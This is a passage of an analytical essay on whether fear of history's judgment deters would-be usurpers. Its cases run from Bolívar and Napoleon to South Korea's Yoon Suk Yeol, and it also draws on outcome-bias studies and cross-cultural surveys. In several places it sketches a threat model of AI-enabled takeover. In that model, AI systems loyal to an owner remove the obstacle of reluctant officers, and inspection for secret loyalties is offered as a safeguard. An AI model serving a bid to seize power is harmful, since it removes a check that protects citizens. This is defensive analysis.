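In 1828 Simón Bolívar took dictatorial power in Colombia without taking a crown. His official title was Liberator President. A convention to reform the constitution broke up in June, a meeting of citizens in Bogotá offered him full authority, and he accepted. In August he issued a decree that let him rule without a legislature and abolished the vice-presidency, which his rival Francisco de Paula Santander held. He was open about what he was doing, and in the accompanying proclamation he asked who could speak of liberty under a dictatorship.

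Frank Safford, a historian at Northwestern University, calls this a coup. In his account, Bolívar was preoccupied above all with glory in these years, and this concern weighed on his actions more than anything else. Bolívar believed the country needed authoritarian government and had a taste for it, so his problem was how to govern that way without damaging his reputation.

If Safford is right, concern for reputation affected the form of power that Bolívar took more than the amount. He was famous for fighting a king and would have looked ridiculous becoming one. A dictatorship was easier to defend because the word still suggested the Roman office that a citizen held during an emergency and then gave up. Bolívar had also held such powers before. In December 1824 he promised to resign his dictatorship in Peru to its Congress, which then met and extended it. He could see 1828 as a similar emergency.

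His concern for his reputation may still have limited how long he ruled. He summoned a congress for 1830, disowned his ministers' scheme to bring in a European prince, and resigned. But he had other reasons to go by then: Venezuela was breaking away, his health was failing, and conspirators had nearly murdered him in his palace. A more serious problem for the legacy argument is that he had clearly described his own temptation in 1826, with the right historical examples, yet he still ruled as a dictator in 1828.

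### South Korea's president and his officers

Washington and Bolívar had to guess how later generations would judge a usurper, whereas in South Korea a court had judged usurpers within living memory. Generals Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo took control of the army on 12 December 1979, weeks after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated. Chun extended martial law across the country in May 1980, and soldiers killed many people while crushing an uprising in the city of Gwangju. Chun ruled until 1988, and Roh, who won an election to succeed him, governed until 1993.

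In July 1995 South Korean prosecutors declined to charge Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo over their coup, arguing that courts could not punish a coup that had succeeded. The public was outraged, and parliament passed a special law to allow a trial. In August 1996 a Seoul court convicted both men, sentencing Chun to death and Roh to twenty-two and a half years in prison. An appeals court reduced the sentences to life and seventeen years, and in December 1997 the president pardoned them both. After years in power, each man lost his good name and spent about two years in prison.

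Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president in 2022, knew this history well. By his own account, as a law student in 1980 he took part in a mock trial that condemned Chun. He later became the country's top prosecutor. While running for president in 2021, he said that many people thought Chun had been good at politics, apart from the coup and Gwangju. The outcry forced him to apologise and showed him how strongly Koreans felt about Chun.

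Concern for his reputation did not stop South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol from declaring martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past heavily armed soldiers and police at the National Assembly and voted to repeal the decree, and the cabinet had to lift it within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

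A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). The special prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that this is the only alternative to a life sentence for the ringleader of an insurrection. In November the Supreme Court held that the martial law was unconstitutional and illegal (Baek, 2026, a Korean article on Yoon's remaining trials). In the most recent ruling, on 4 December, an appeal court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would give him a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

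Yoon denies that he attempted a coup. In the final statement of his appeal, he insisted that he had never even thought of a long dictatorship, Choi (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24. He said he had wanted to alert the public to a crisis, because the opposition was impeaching officials and cutting the budget, and had expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law. The 26-page text contained no apology. The Korean reporters Hong and Lee (2026) quote him as saying in the same speech that he had resolved to fight alongside the people even if he had to stand in front and take the crossfire.

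A man facing a possible death sentence has good reason to describe his motives favorably, and the trial court rejected his account. But if he believed even part of it, Chun's disgrace would not have deterred him, because he did not think he was doing what Chun had done. The remark about crossfire suggests that he expected blame and thought it brave to accept it. South Korea had given him about as clear a warning as any country could, but the warning failed because it did not meet the third condition of the legacy argument, that the leader expects people who know the facts to condemn him.

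Many of the people under him held back. Won (2025) names several in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the special forces' helicopters by 40 minutes, refusing three times to let them enter Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly, but told troops not to cross the bridge that led there. The legal director of the military's counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. According to an opposition lawmaker's account in The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024), counterintelligence troops at the election commission stalled by going to a convenience store and eating instant noodles until the Assembly had voted.

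The officers who held back have mostly explained their decisions in terms of law and duty. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki testified that soldiers owe obedience only when their mission is to defend the country and its people. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) quotes General Kwak Jong-keun as saying that he judged the order "clearly illegal". Yoon disputes Kwak's account, arguing from phone records that Kwak told his men to drag lawmakers out before he and Yoon had spoken. The officers may also have been influenced by what had happened to Chun and his men. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) argues that the memory of Gwangju and four decades of work towards accountability made the difference. This is plausible, since a film about the 1979 coup had drawn some 13 million cinema-goers only a year earlier.

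The closest thing to direct testimony about memory comes from Shin Won-sik, who was defence minister in March 2024, when Yoon spoke at a private dinner about some extraordinary measure. Financial News' *Shin Won-sik Says Yoon's Remarks on the Military's Role* (2026) reports that Shin testified at the appeal that he had taken the remark too seriously because of trauma from the 1979 coup, which happened when he was a cadet at the military academy. He added that his reaction had nothing to do with Yoon, and his testimony as a whole helped the defence. Still, if he was right about his own feelings, the memory of one coup made a senior official quick to suspect another, though this is different from fearing for his own reputation.

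The ages of the officers who resisted also complicate the idea. The Asia News Network column *Who do the soldiers stand for?* observes that field commanders in their forties tended to hold back, while generals in their fifties tried to carry out most of the orders. The generals were young adults when Chun and Roh stood trial, and the field commanders were still at school. If personal memory of the trials restrained people, the generals should have been more cautious. Perhaps history learned in a classroom affects people more than history they lived through, or perhaps the generals had more to gain from pleasing the president.

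The evidence that concern for how they would be remembered restrained Yoon's subordinates is suggestive at best, but it is stronger than the evidence that it restrained Yoon, because many of them did hold back. Suppose a plot needs ten key officers, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35% (0.9^10). Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the figure is only illustrative. Still, a little reluctance in each officer, whether from conscience, law or fear of disgrace, can be a serious obstacle for the leader. If AI systems do the officers' work and obey their owner, that obstacle disappears and only the leader's concern for reputation could still matter, so South Korea is a poor precedent for a coup that uses AI systems instead of officers.

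### Paying leaders to leave

Another approach is to reward restraint. The Sudanese-born telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim set up a foundation in 2006 that offers the Ibrahim Prize to former African heads of state or government. To qualify, a leader must have won office democratically, kept to the constitutional term, left within the previous three years and shown exceptional leadership. The winner receives $5 million over ten years, and the original terms added $200,000 a year for life after that. In the model, such a prize raises R, the value of holding back, through both money and fame.

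The committee chose only six winners in the fourteen annual rounds from 2007 to 2020: Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, Festus Mogae of Botswana, Pedro Pires of Cape Verde, Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger. It found nobody good enough in the other eight rounds. It also gave Nelson Mandela an honorary award.

It is hard to find evidence that the prize has changed what any leader did. Chissano left office in 2005, before it existed. Mogae stepped down at the end of a ten-year limit in a country with a tradition of orderly successions, so he would very probably have left without it. Five million dollars is also a small sum to a ruler who can loot a treasury, so the offer will appeal mainly to leaders who don't plan to. And the prize does nothing to discourage people who were never eligible for it, such as the soldiers who overthrew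 Issoufou's elected successor in July 2023.

A study comparing leaders nearing their term limits before and after 2006 might detect some effect, but elections, foreign aid and constitutions were also changing in those years. Even a clear result would not show whether leaders were motivated by honour, money or both.

### Restraint that nobody sees

The Ibrahim committee can identify its candidates because everyone knows when a president's term ends, but most restraint leaves no public record. A general who thinks about a coup for one evening and drops the idea has good reason to tell nobody. Historians can't distinguish him from a general who never thought about it, or from one who wanted power badly but saw that he would lose. The shortage of clear cases is therefore only weak evidence against the legacy argument, since concern for reputation might have stopped many people without anyone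 else knowing.

The best evidence would be a private statement, written at the time, in which someone with a real chance of seizing power gave his reputation as the reason for declining. Bolívar's letter to Páez comes close to this standard, but he later became a dictator, which casts doubt on even this kind of statement.

Concern for reputation is also a weaker motive when people can't see the power that someone declines to use. Washington's resignation brought him fame because he had commanded an army in public view, and he took care to keep proof that he had turned down a crown. The head of an AI company would find it much harder to earn that kind of credit, because he would have to convince people that his systems could have taken over the country and that he chose not to use them that way. If they believed him, any sensible government would first react with alarm.

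He could instead give up the power publicly before anyone was sure he had it, for example by letting outsiders inspect his systems for secret loyalties. That might earn him some admiration, though less than Washington got, because nobody would know how much he had given up. The inspections would also make the country safer whether or not he cared about his reputation.

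## Why have people who seized power expected history to approve?

Many rulers before Yoon Suk Yeol also broke their country's rules while casting themselves as its defenders. Several famous usurpers, and some people who tried and failed to seize power, said openly that later generations would take their side. A leader who believes this doesn't meet the third condition of the legacy argument, because he doesn't expect condemnation.

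### Machiavelli's excuse for Romulus

Machiavelli warns in chapter I.10 of the *Discourses* that founders of tyrannies earn infamy, but one chapter earlier he gives ambitious people an excuse. Chapter I.9 concerns Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, who killed his brother Remus and later consented to the murder of Titus Tatius, with whom he shared the throne. Machiavelli admits that many people will think this a bad example. But he argues that a state hardly ever gets good institutions, or a thorough reform, unless one person designs them, so a wise founder should try to hold authority alone. He thinks a good result should excuse what the founder did to achieve it. He blames people who use violence to destroy things, not those who use it to put things in order, as he believes Romulus did.

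Machiavelli excuses a founder only if he wants to serve the common good and does not leave his power to an heir, who might use for ambition what the founder used well. He judges that Romulus meant well because Romulus set up a senate at once and kept only the command of the army in war and the right to summon the senators. When the Romans later drove out their kings, they had to change little except to replace the king with two annual consuls.

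All of this evidence appeared after the killings. When a leader is deciding whether to seize power, nobody can check whether he will share it or give it up, and he has only his own opinion of his intentions to go on. Machiavelli's excuse also depends on luck. In the same chapter he praises Cleomenes, a king of Sparta who killed the ephors, the city's chief magistrates, to restore its ancient laws. Machiavelli thinks this might have made Cleomenes as famous as Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver, but the Macedonians attacked and defeated him.

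Believing that success will vindicate him can change a leader's decision even if he cares about his reputation as much as ever. Suppose, using the invented numbers in the model above, that L, the weight he gives to condemnation, is 25. An attempt is then worth 25 − 0.75 × 25, or about 6, which is less than the 10 he gets by holding back. If he becomes convinced that posterity will excuse a success, and lowers s from 0.6 to 0.1, his overall chance of condemnation falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The attempt is now worth 12.5, so he goes ahead.

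### Blaming the other side

In 27 BC some Roman senators wanted to give Octavian, Julius Caesar's heir, the name Romulus, as a second founder of the city. According to the historian Cassius Dio, Octavian wanted the name too, but he saw that people would suspect him of wanting to be king, so he took the name Augustus instead. He had raised a private army at nineteen, marched on Rome in 43 BC to make himself consul, and joined two other commanders in publishing lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. He had then gained sole control by defeating one of those commanders, Mark Antony.

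Augustus left an account of his career for public display, the *Res Gestae* (*The Deeds of the Divine Augustus* in one English translation). He begins with his private army, which he says he used to free a state "oppressed by the domination of a faction", and he leaves out the killing lists. Milestone Documents' *Deeds of the Divine Augustus* points out that he calls his enemies in the civil wars a faction, pirates or assassins, although they held commands from the Senate that were as lawful as his own.

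Augustus also describes the end of the Republic as its restoration. In a translation hosted by Fordham University, he says that he served for ten years as one of three men appointed to re-establish the Republic, and that he refused both the dictatorship and a perpetual consulship. Close to these statements, he mentions thirteen consulships and thirty-seven years of a tribune's powers, which included a veto. In chapter 34 he claims that he handed the state back to the Senate and people after the civil wars, and that from then on he had more influence than anyone else but no more legal power than his colleagues in each office.

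Livius' *Augustus, Res Gestae* calls Augustus' account of his deeds propaganda and says it tells us how he wanted to be remembered. Both descriptions seem right. He wanted gratitude for rescuing the Republic, and argued that he had never seized anything. His biographer Suetonius quotes an edict in which Augustus hoped that people would call him the author of the best possible constitution, and that its foundations would last after his death. He therefore seems to have cared strongly about his legacy. Like Bolívar, he showed this most clearly in the titles he refused.

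Fidel Castro also accused his opponent of being the usurper, and with much better reason, since Fulgencio Batista had taken over Cuba in a military coup on 10 March 1952. On 26 July 1953 Castro, then a young lawyer, led an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba, hoping to capture weapons and start an uprising. The attack failed, and he received a fifteen-year sentence, according to Brown University's introduction to *History Will Absolve Me*.

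Castro (1953) conducted his own defence and argued in *History Will Absolve Me* that the prosecutor was using the wrong law, because it punished risings against the constitutional powers of the state and Batista's government was not constitutional. Under Batista's new statutes, the president chose the cabinet and the cabinet chose the president, and two-thirds of the cabinet could rewrite the constitution. Castro appealed to the right of resistance in the 1940 constitution and to a long line of writers on tyranny, including Aquinas, Milton and Locke. He also quoted with approval a French revolutionary declaration that free men should condemn to death anyone who seizes sovereignty.

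Castro expected posterity to hate usurpers and to see Batista as the usurper. But his argument for removing Batista didn't justify whatever government came next. Castro took power in 1959 and kept it until he fell ill in 2006, without ever holding a competitive national election. His courtroom speech had called for the return of the 1940 constitution. His government instead issued a Fundamental Law that let the cabinet make laws, one of the things he had complained about in court.

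### Necessity

Napoleon Bonaparte admitted that he had seized power but claimed that he had no choice. In November 1799, he and a group of politicians overthrew the Directory, the five-man executive that governed France. Soldiers drove elected deputies out of their meeting hall. He became first consul and, in 1804, emperor. After his defeat at Waterloo in 1815, the British exiled him to the island of Saint Helena, where his companion Emmanuel de Las Cases wrote down what he said.

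In July 1816, according to *Le Mémorial de Sainte-Hélène*, Napoleon defended the coup that brought him to power. He said people would go on debating whether the plotters had broken the law, but that such abstractions belonged in books and speeches and had to give way to necessity. One might as well accuse a sailor of vandalism for cutting down his masts to keep the ship from sinking. He said the country would have been lost without the plotters, and they saved it. Instead of making excuses, they should follow the example of a Roman and proudly tell their accusers to come and thank the gods with them. He probably meant Scipio, who is said to have answered charges against him by leading the crowd to give thanks for his victory over Hannibal.

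Napoleon also argued that everyone in politics agreed the government had to change and each party was trying to change it in its own way, so his coup only forestalled someone else's. The radical Jacobins had offered to make him dictator, but he chose the moderates and doubted that the other parties would have done better. Las Cases adds some evidence that the emergency was real. After the coup, the treasury did not have enough money to send a courier, and the war ministry did not know how large the army was because it was not paying, feeding or clothing the soldiers.

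These details may explain why many people welcomed the coup. But an emergency excuses only what it requires, and it does not entitle the person who acts to keep power afterward. An empty treasury in 1799 does not explain why Napoleon needed to become consul for life in 1802 or emperor in 1804. He said that only people more distant in time and less involved could judge the affair soundly, but he had already told them what to conclude.

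On 15 February 2025, four weeks into his second term as US president, Donald Trump posted on social media that "He who saves his Country does not violate any Law." People often attribute the line to Napoleon, and it is close to what Las Cases reports. Trump had won an election, so he was not defending a seizure of power, and he did not mention posterity. He didn't explain what he meant, but courts had begun to block some of his orders, and many readers took the post as a reply. His claim is stronger than Napoleon's in one respect, because Napoleon set the question of legality aside, while Trump denied that a saviour can break the law at all. He did not say who decides whether the country needs saving. If the saviour decides, the rule would excuse any usurper who believes he is saving the country.

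### Results, and the people who inherit them

Napoleon also expected credit for what he had built. In Las Cases's entry for late November 1815 (English translation, Project Gutenberg), he boasts that his code of laws did France more good than all its earlier laws together, and that his schools "are preparing generations yet unknown". If he was right, his schools would teach many of the people who later judged him, and his code would govern their property and marriages. People who grow up in a new order tend to value it and may forgive its founder. Americans, for instance, seldom worry that their country began with treason against a king.

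Napoleon said that when he came to power, people wished he would become a Washington, but they did not understand the circumstances. In America he would gladly have been one, and would have deserved little credit for it, since no other course would have been reasonable there. There is some truth in this, because Washington probably could not have made himself dictator. Napoleon thought that even Washington would have failed in France, which faced conflict at home and invasion from abroad. He himself "could only have been a *Crowned Washington*", and only after he had beaten the other kings and gained a universal dictatorship. "To this I aspired; can that be thought a crime?" Afterwards, he said, he would have shown Washington's moderation. Even Sulla, a hated Roman dictator, had managed to resign, so Napoleon saw no reason why a man "followed only by blessings" should find it hard. The plan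 depended on a victory at Moscow, and he lost there.

Nobody can prove that Napoleon would not have stepped back after conquering Europe. But he kept putting it off until after the next victory, and by the time he marched on Moscow he had ruled for more than twelve years. His reason for never promising to step back was that people would have thought the promise hypocritical. A leader who reasons like this can see himself as another Washington indefinitely without giving up any power.

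According to Open Book Publishers' *Political Hegemony and European Union*, Napoleon told Las Cases in November 1816 that he had hoped to give Europe common laws, principles and interests, and to advance into posterity "attended by the blessings of the future ages". He felt worthy of this glory, even though the good results he wanted credit for had never happened.

Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a coup in May 1961 and ruled until his own intelligence chief shot him in 1979. From 1972, a new constitution allowed him to stay in office indefinitely. The country grew much richer under him, and he could point to that in his defense. People who knew him report that he used to tell his critics to spit on his grave, and the journalist Cho Gab-je made the phrase the title of a long biography. The remark comes from other people's memories, so its exact wording and occasion are uncertain.

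It is also ambiguous. Park may have been confident that nobody would want to spit once they saw what he had achieved, in which case he expected the outcome to vindicate him, as Napoleon did. Or he may have meant that people could despise him if they liked, as long as the country got rich. A leader of this second kind may correctly foresee condemnation and still seize power, because he thinks his goal is worth being condemned for. He fails the fifth condition of the legacy argument instead of the third, and better information about how posterity would judge him would not stop him.

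### Appealing to a higher court

Adolf Hitler appealed to history's judgment in 1924 without any results to point to. His attempt to overthrow the German government the previous November had collapsed within a day, and he was on trial for treason in Munich. In his closing speech on 27 March, *Hitler's Speech at the Putsch Trial* (Hitler, 1924), he told the judges that even if they pronounced the accused guilty a thousand times, the goddess of the "Eternal Court of History" would smile and tear up the verdict, "For she acquits us."

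Hitler said that court would judge the accused by their motives, as Germans who had wanted the best for their people and were willing to fight and die, rather than ask whether they had committed treason. In the German text, *Die Rede Hitlers während des Prozesses zum Hitler-Ludendorff-Putsch*, he names a former quartermaster-general of the old army among the men it would judge. This was Erich Ludendorff, a famous First World War commander and one of the defendants, so the appeal to posterity also relied on a war hero's reputation. Hitler had made the same argument when the trial opened. In *Hitler’s Opening Statement* (1924), he admitted the facts but denied guilt because he felt like a good German, not a traitor.

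An appeal to motive protects a usurper more than an appeal to results, because he can still make it if he fails. In the example above, the leader who trusted in good results lowered only his estimate of s, the chance of condemnation after a success. A leader who thinks pure intentions excuse everything will also lower his estimate of f, the chance of condemnation after a failure. If both estimates are 0.1, an attempt is worth 22.5 to him, and concern for his reputation barely affects his decision.

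Hitler clearly thought about how people would remember him. In the same speech he said that he would find the title of minister ridiculous once he had destroyed Marxism. He recalled feeling proud at the grave of the composer Richard Wagner that Wagner and many other great Germans had left posterity their names without their titles. He also predicted that his followers would grow from bands into battalions and then divisions, and he seems to have expected that people like them would one day judge him. The court treated his defiance leniently. The presiding judge barely hid his sympathy for the accused and let Hitler give an opening speech of about three and a half hours. Hitler was sentenced to five years, with parole possible after six months, and Ludendorff went free.

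Castro's politics were very different from Hitler's, but he closed his own speech in much the same way: "Condemn me. It does not matter. History will absolve me." He thanked the judges for letting him speak and said he did not fear prison. Earlier he had said it hardly mattered that a court had convicted his comrades if the people would later condemn Batista. In Tacitus, the historian Cremutius Cordus makes a similar appeal to posterity before a Roman treason court, where he is on trial only for writing a book. An innocent person facing a corrupt court and a would-be dictator facing an honest one both have every reason to talk like this, so a defendant's contempt for the judges doesn't show which kind of defendant he is.

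### Adam Smith's reply

Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, thought people who seize power deceive themselves when they expect to be forgiven for it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, part I, section iii, chapter 3, he describes an ambitious man who leaves the path of virtue to gain a high position, telling himself that he will then behave so well that "the lustre of his future conduct will entirely cover, or efface, the foulness" of how he rose. Smith notes that in many countries candidates for the highest positions are above the law and don't fear having to answer for their methods if they win, and that some resort to murder, rebellion and civil war.

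In Smith's view, most people who try to seize power fail, and even those who succeed are disappointed. The ambitious man's real aim is honour, but his crimes have spoiled the honour of his position in his own eyes and in other people's. He may try to forget them through pleasure, public business or war, but he keeps remembering what he did and assumes that everyone else must remember it too. Smith's example is Caesar, who dismissed his guards but remained suspicious, and was still haunted by the memory of Pharsalus, the battle that decided his civil war. Caesar told the Senate that he knew of plots against him and had lived long enough for nature and for glory. Smith answers that a man so hated by people he wanted as friends had lived too long for real glory.

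Smith describes this hope acutely, but his argument against it is weaker. He assumes that the usurper privately agrees that his methods were foul. Someone who remembers his coup as a rescue won't feel guilty about it. Las Cases gives some idea of how Napoleon felt about his own past, at least in company. On the anniversary of Waterloo in June 1816, Napoleon covered his eyes and wondered aloud whether treachery or misfortune had beaten him (volume 2 on Project Gutenberg). A few weeks later, he followed his defence of Brumaire with a funny story about Sieyès, his main partner in the coup. Sieyès showed him a cabinet containing 800,000 francs, which the directors had put aside for members leaving office, and then kept 600,000 for himself. Napoleon was upset about the defeat but apparently not about the coup. He may have hidden his remorse from Las Cases, but Smith offers no evidence that usurpers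 generally feel any.

Even if Smith is right, the ambitious man's remorse comes too late to deter him, because he feels it only after he has taken power. Deterrence depends on what he expects beforehand, when by Smith's own account he is flattering himself. The chapter could help only someone who read it before seizing power and recognised himself in it.

### Did they expect approval beforehand?

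Most of these men were explaining something they had already done. Defendants want to impress an audience, and exiles have plenty of time to improve their stories. A usurper who says that posterity will approve may have believed it when he acted, may have come to believe it later because it was comforting, or may never have believed it. His words count directly against the legacy argument only if he already expected approval when he decided to seize power.

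Augustus finished the *Res Gestae* near the end of his life, more than fifty years after he raised his army. The one good piece of earlier evidence comes from November 44 BC, when the orator Cicero told his friend Atticus about a speech that the young man had just made in Rome. Augustus had stretched out his hand towards a statue of Caesar and sworn by his hope of winning his adoptive father's honours. Cicero commented that he would rather not be saved by such a person. The oath shows that Augustus wanted glory before he had power, but not that he already saw himself as the restorer of the Republic, a role for which Caesar was an odd model.

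In Napoleon's case the conversations came sixteen years or more after the coup, with a companion who had told him that France's honour and his own memory required him to write his history. His words during the coup are better evidence. On its second day he complained to the upper house that people were slandering him with talk of Caesar, Cromwell and military government. So he knew that later writers might compare him to Caesar or Cromwell, and he went ahead anyway. But he was trying to win over nervous legislators, so his denial is weak evidence of what he privately expected. When news of Washington's death reached France early in 1800, he ordered the army to mourn for ten days, seemingly to invite comparison with Washington instead.

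Hitler and Castro provide the best evidence on when the expectation of approval forms. After a failed attempt to seize power, and years before gaining it, each man publicly predicted that posterity would acquit him. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and used the office to destroy the republic. Castro returned to Cuba with a small armed force in 1956 and won a little over two years later. Their predictions do not show what either man thought before his first attempt.

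But both speeches were also political campaigning, and the text of Castro's is uncertain. According to one passage of Milestone Documents' *Fidel Castro*, his supporters pieced it together in 1954 from lines he had written in lemon juice between the lines of letters, then printed 20,000 copies. According to another, he wrote it in prison before the trial. In a letter from prison in April 1954, he advised a comrade to smile at everyone for now, since there would be time later to crush all the cockroaches together. The moderate programme in the speech was therefore probably not a full account of what he intended, though his confidence in posterity may still have been sincere.

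On the day of their 1961 coup, Park and his fellow officers promised to hand power to honest civilian politicians and return to their military duties once they had finished their work. They were already justifying the coup as a temporary necessity when they carried it out. Park left the army in 1963 and ran for president. Yoon's 2021 remark about Chun's political skill is also early evidence of thinking in terms of outcomes, but he was talking about someone else.

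None of these cases includes a private statement from before the seizure of power in which the usurper says he expects posterity to approve. The cases also don't show how common such expectations are, because these men are famous partly for their memorable appeals to history, and someone who expected condemnation and did not try to seize power would have left no such speech to quote.

Still, an excuse that one man invents after seizing power is available to the next before he acts. *Deeds of the Divine Augustus* suggests that Augustus may have meant his account partly as guidance for later emperors. Napoleon borrowed his defence of Brumaire from a Roman, and Páez used Napoleon's example to urge Bolívar to take a crown. Anyone now thinking of seizing power can find in books a reason to expect forgiveness, whether or not the people who first gave it believed it.

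## Does history condemn those who seize power?

If Napoleon and Castro misjudged posterity, a leader who knew more about how later generations have treated people who took power illegitimately might still hold back. That treatment has been much less consistent than the phrase "history condemns usurpers" suggests.

### Who gets called a usurper

Sir John Harington, a courtier of Elizabeth I, asked in a couplet why treason never prospers, and answered that "if it prosper, none dare call it treason". The word "dare" suggests that people know it was treason but are afraid to say so, yet later generations, who have nothing to fear, often sincerely don't think of it as treason. In 1483 Richard III took the English crown from his twelve-year-old nephew. Two years later Henry Tudor, whose hereditary claim was very weak, took it from Richard, who died in battle. Many people still think of Richard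 as a usurper but of Henry as the founder of the Tudor dynasty.

The claim that history condemns usurpers is nearly circular, because "usurper" is mostly a name for people whom later generations condemned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people seize power. Later generations condemn forty of them as usurpers and remember the other sixty as founders, liberators or strong rulers. Someone who looks up famous usurpers will find only the forty and may conclude that condemnation is certain. But for a leader deciding whether to seize power, the relevant figure is forty in a hundred. A fair count has to include everyone who seized power, whatever they are called now.

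In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the theory that governments get their authority from the consent of the people. He replied that almost all governments on record began "either on usurpation or conquest, or both". Subjects obey a new ruler out of fear at first, but they gradually come to regard a family they once considered usurpers as their lawful princes. They accept the family because it has ruled for so long, not because they think they ever agreed to it. Hume adds that people all over the Roman world were very grateful to Augustus for the authority he had established over them by violence, because the empire had grown too large for the republic to govern.

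Hume's account is less encouraging for a usurper than it first appears. He imagines one who banishes the royal family and rules for ten or twelve years without a murmur of revolt, yet whose subjects still hate his treason and welcome the old prince back with joy. He also notes that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while its rival's supporters seemed to grow more numerous every day. A usurper's family may therefore have to rule for several generations before people accept it. Even then, Hume is mostly explaining why people obey a dynasty, not why they would admire its founder. Most of them, he says, never ask how it began. That could be enough for a usurper who only wants to escape blame, but not for one who wants glory.

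### Judging by results

In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called "Moral Luck", about whether things outside a person's control can affect how much blame he deserves. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. Williams argued that only success as a painter could justify the choice, and that the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Even success might not let him justify the choice to his family, who would still have a fair complaint.

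Nagel applied the idea to revolutionaries. He wrote that if the American Revolution had failed bloodily and led to worse repression, Washington, Jefferson and Franklin would still have made a noble attempt, but they would also have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. Someone who starts a violent revolt risks his moral standing as well as lives, because the result partly determines what he has done.

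Nagel did not think this made sense of blame. He thought people hold two conflicting beliefs: that nobody deserves blame for what he can't control, and that what a person is answerable for depends partly on results. If he is right that the second belief is deeply held, even careful and honest historians will keep judging usurpers partly by results. His example also limits how much luck can matter. The Americans' attempt would still have been noble if it had failed, so by the same reasoning a selfish attempt should still be selfish if it succeeds. Williams's point about the painter's family would apply to the people a usurper imprisons or kills, however well the country does afterwards.

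Outcome bias is the related habit of rating a decision as better because it turned out well. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five studies of it with undergraduates. In one case from the first study, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from clearly correct to inexcusable. They rated it more favorably when the patient lived than when he died, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. Other studies in the paper found the same pattern with gambles for money. Students whom the researchers asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, even though it did.

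The first study had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people recruited online, and registered their plan in advance. They also changed the design so that each person saw only one kind of outcome, which makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers are testing, and they found the bias again. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a public list of replications, records this as the only replication so far and marks it as successful.

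Knowing the result can also make people think it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found that this bias is independent of the tendency to judge decisions by their results. People may therefore think better of a successful usurper's decision because it worked, and may also think he must have seen that it would.

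These experiments support only part of the case for vindication by outcome. The doctor was trying to help a patient and had the right to make the decision, whereas a usurper has no such right and may have had to lie or kill. We can't tell from these experiments whether a good result would also excuse him, so it is better to look at what people think of actual rulers.

### Conquerors and dictators in 37 countries

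In the widest survey, *"Heroes" and "Villains" of World History across Cultures* (2015), Hanke, Liu and colleagues asked 6,902 university students in 37 countries to rate 40 historical figures from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), with 4 as neutral. They collected most of the answers in 2007 and 2008. Albert Einstein came first, with 6.11. The table lists some of the political and military figures and how each gained power.

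| Figure | How he gained power | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Won election after giving up his army | 4.79 |
| Alexander the Great | Inherited a kingdom and conquered others | 4.74 |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | Rose through the ruling party | 4.19 |
| Napoleon | Military coup | 4.07 |
| Genghis Khan | Conquest | 3.81 |
| Lenin | Armed seizure of power | 3.66 |
| Mao Zedong | Civil war | 3.50 |
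| Joseph Stalin | Rose through the ruling party | 2.84 |
| Saddam Hussein | Forced out an ally who had come to power in a coup | 2.41 |
| Adolf Hitler | Appointed chancellor, then destroyed the republic | 1.76 |

The students rated Washington, who gave up power, only 0.72 points above Napoleon, who seized it, and almost level with Alexander. They rated Gorbachev, who mostly declined to use force to hold his empire together, barely above Napoleon. A wider gap between rulers who gave up power and those who seized it would better support the legacy argument. These ratings suggest that R in the model above, the reward for restraint, may be small outside the country that benefited.

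Hanke and colleagues think that conquerors' ratings move towards the middle of the scale as living memories fade. They contrast Genghis Khan's nearly neutral rating with that of George W. Bush, whom the students had seen on the news and who averaged 2.58, lower than Stalin. The students seem to have been reacting partly to how recent a figure was. Some may not have known much about the older figures, but they were instructed to rate everyone anyway.

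Students in different countries also agreed less about villains than about heroes. Differences between countries accounted for an average of 18% of the variation in ratings for the eight lowest-rated figures, and 10% for the eight highest-rated. The researchers sorted the students into groups by their overall pattern of answers. One group, which they called "Political Realists", rated communist dictators and conquerors somewhat positively. It included 16% of the whole sample, 82% of the students in China and almost none of those in the United States.

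These are the opinions of university students in the late 2000s, who were not asked to judge how each person gained power. Hitler's rating reflects genocide and a world war much more than his destruction of the German republic. To learn whether people forgive an illegitimate seizure of power, we need to look at how they judge particular rulers of their own countries.

### Stalin and Mao

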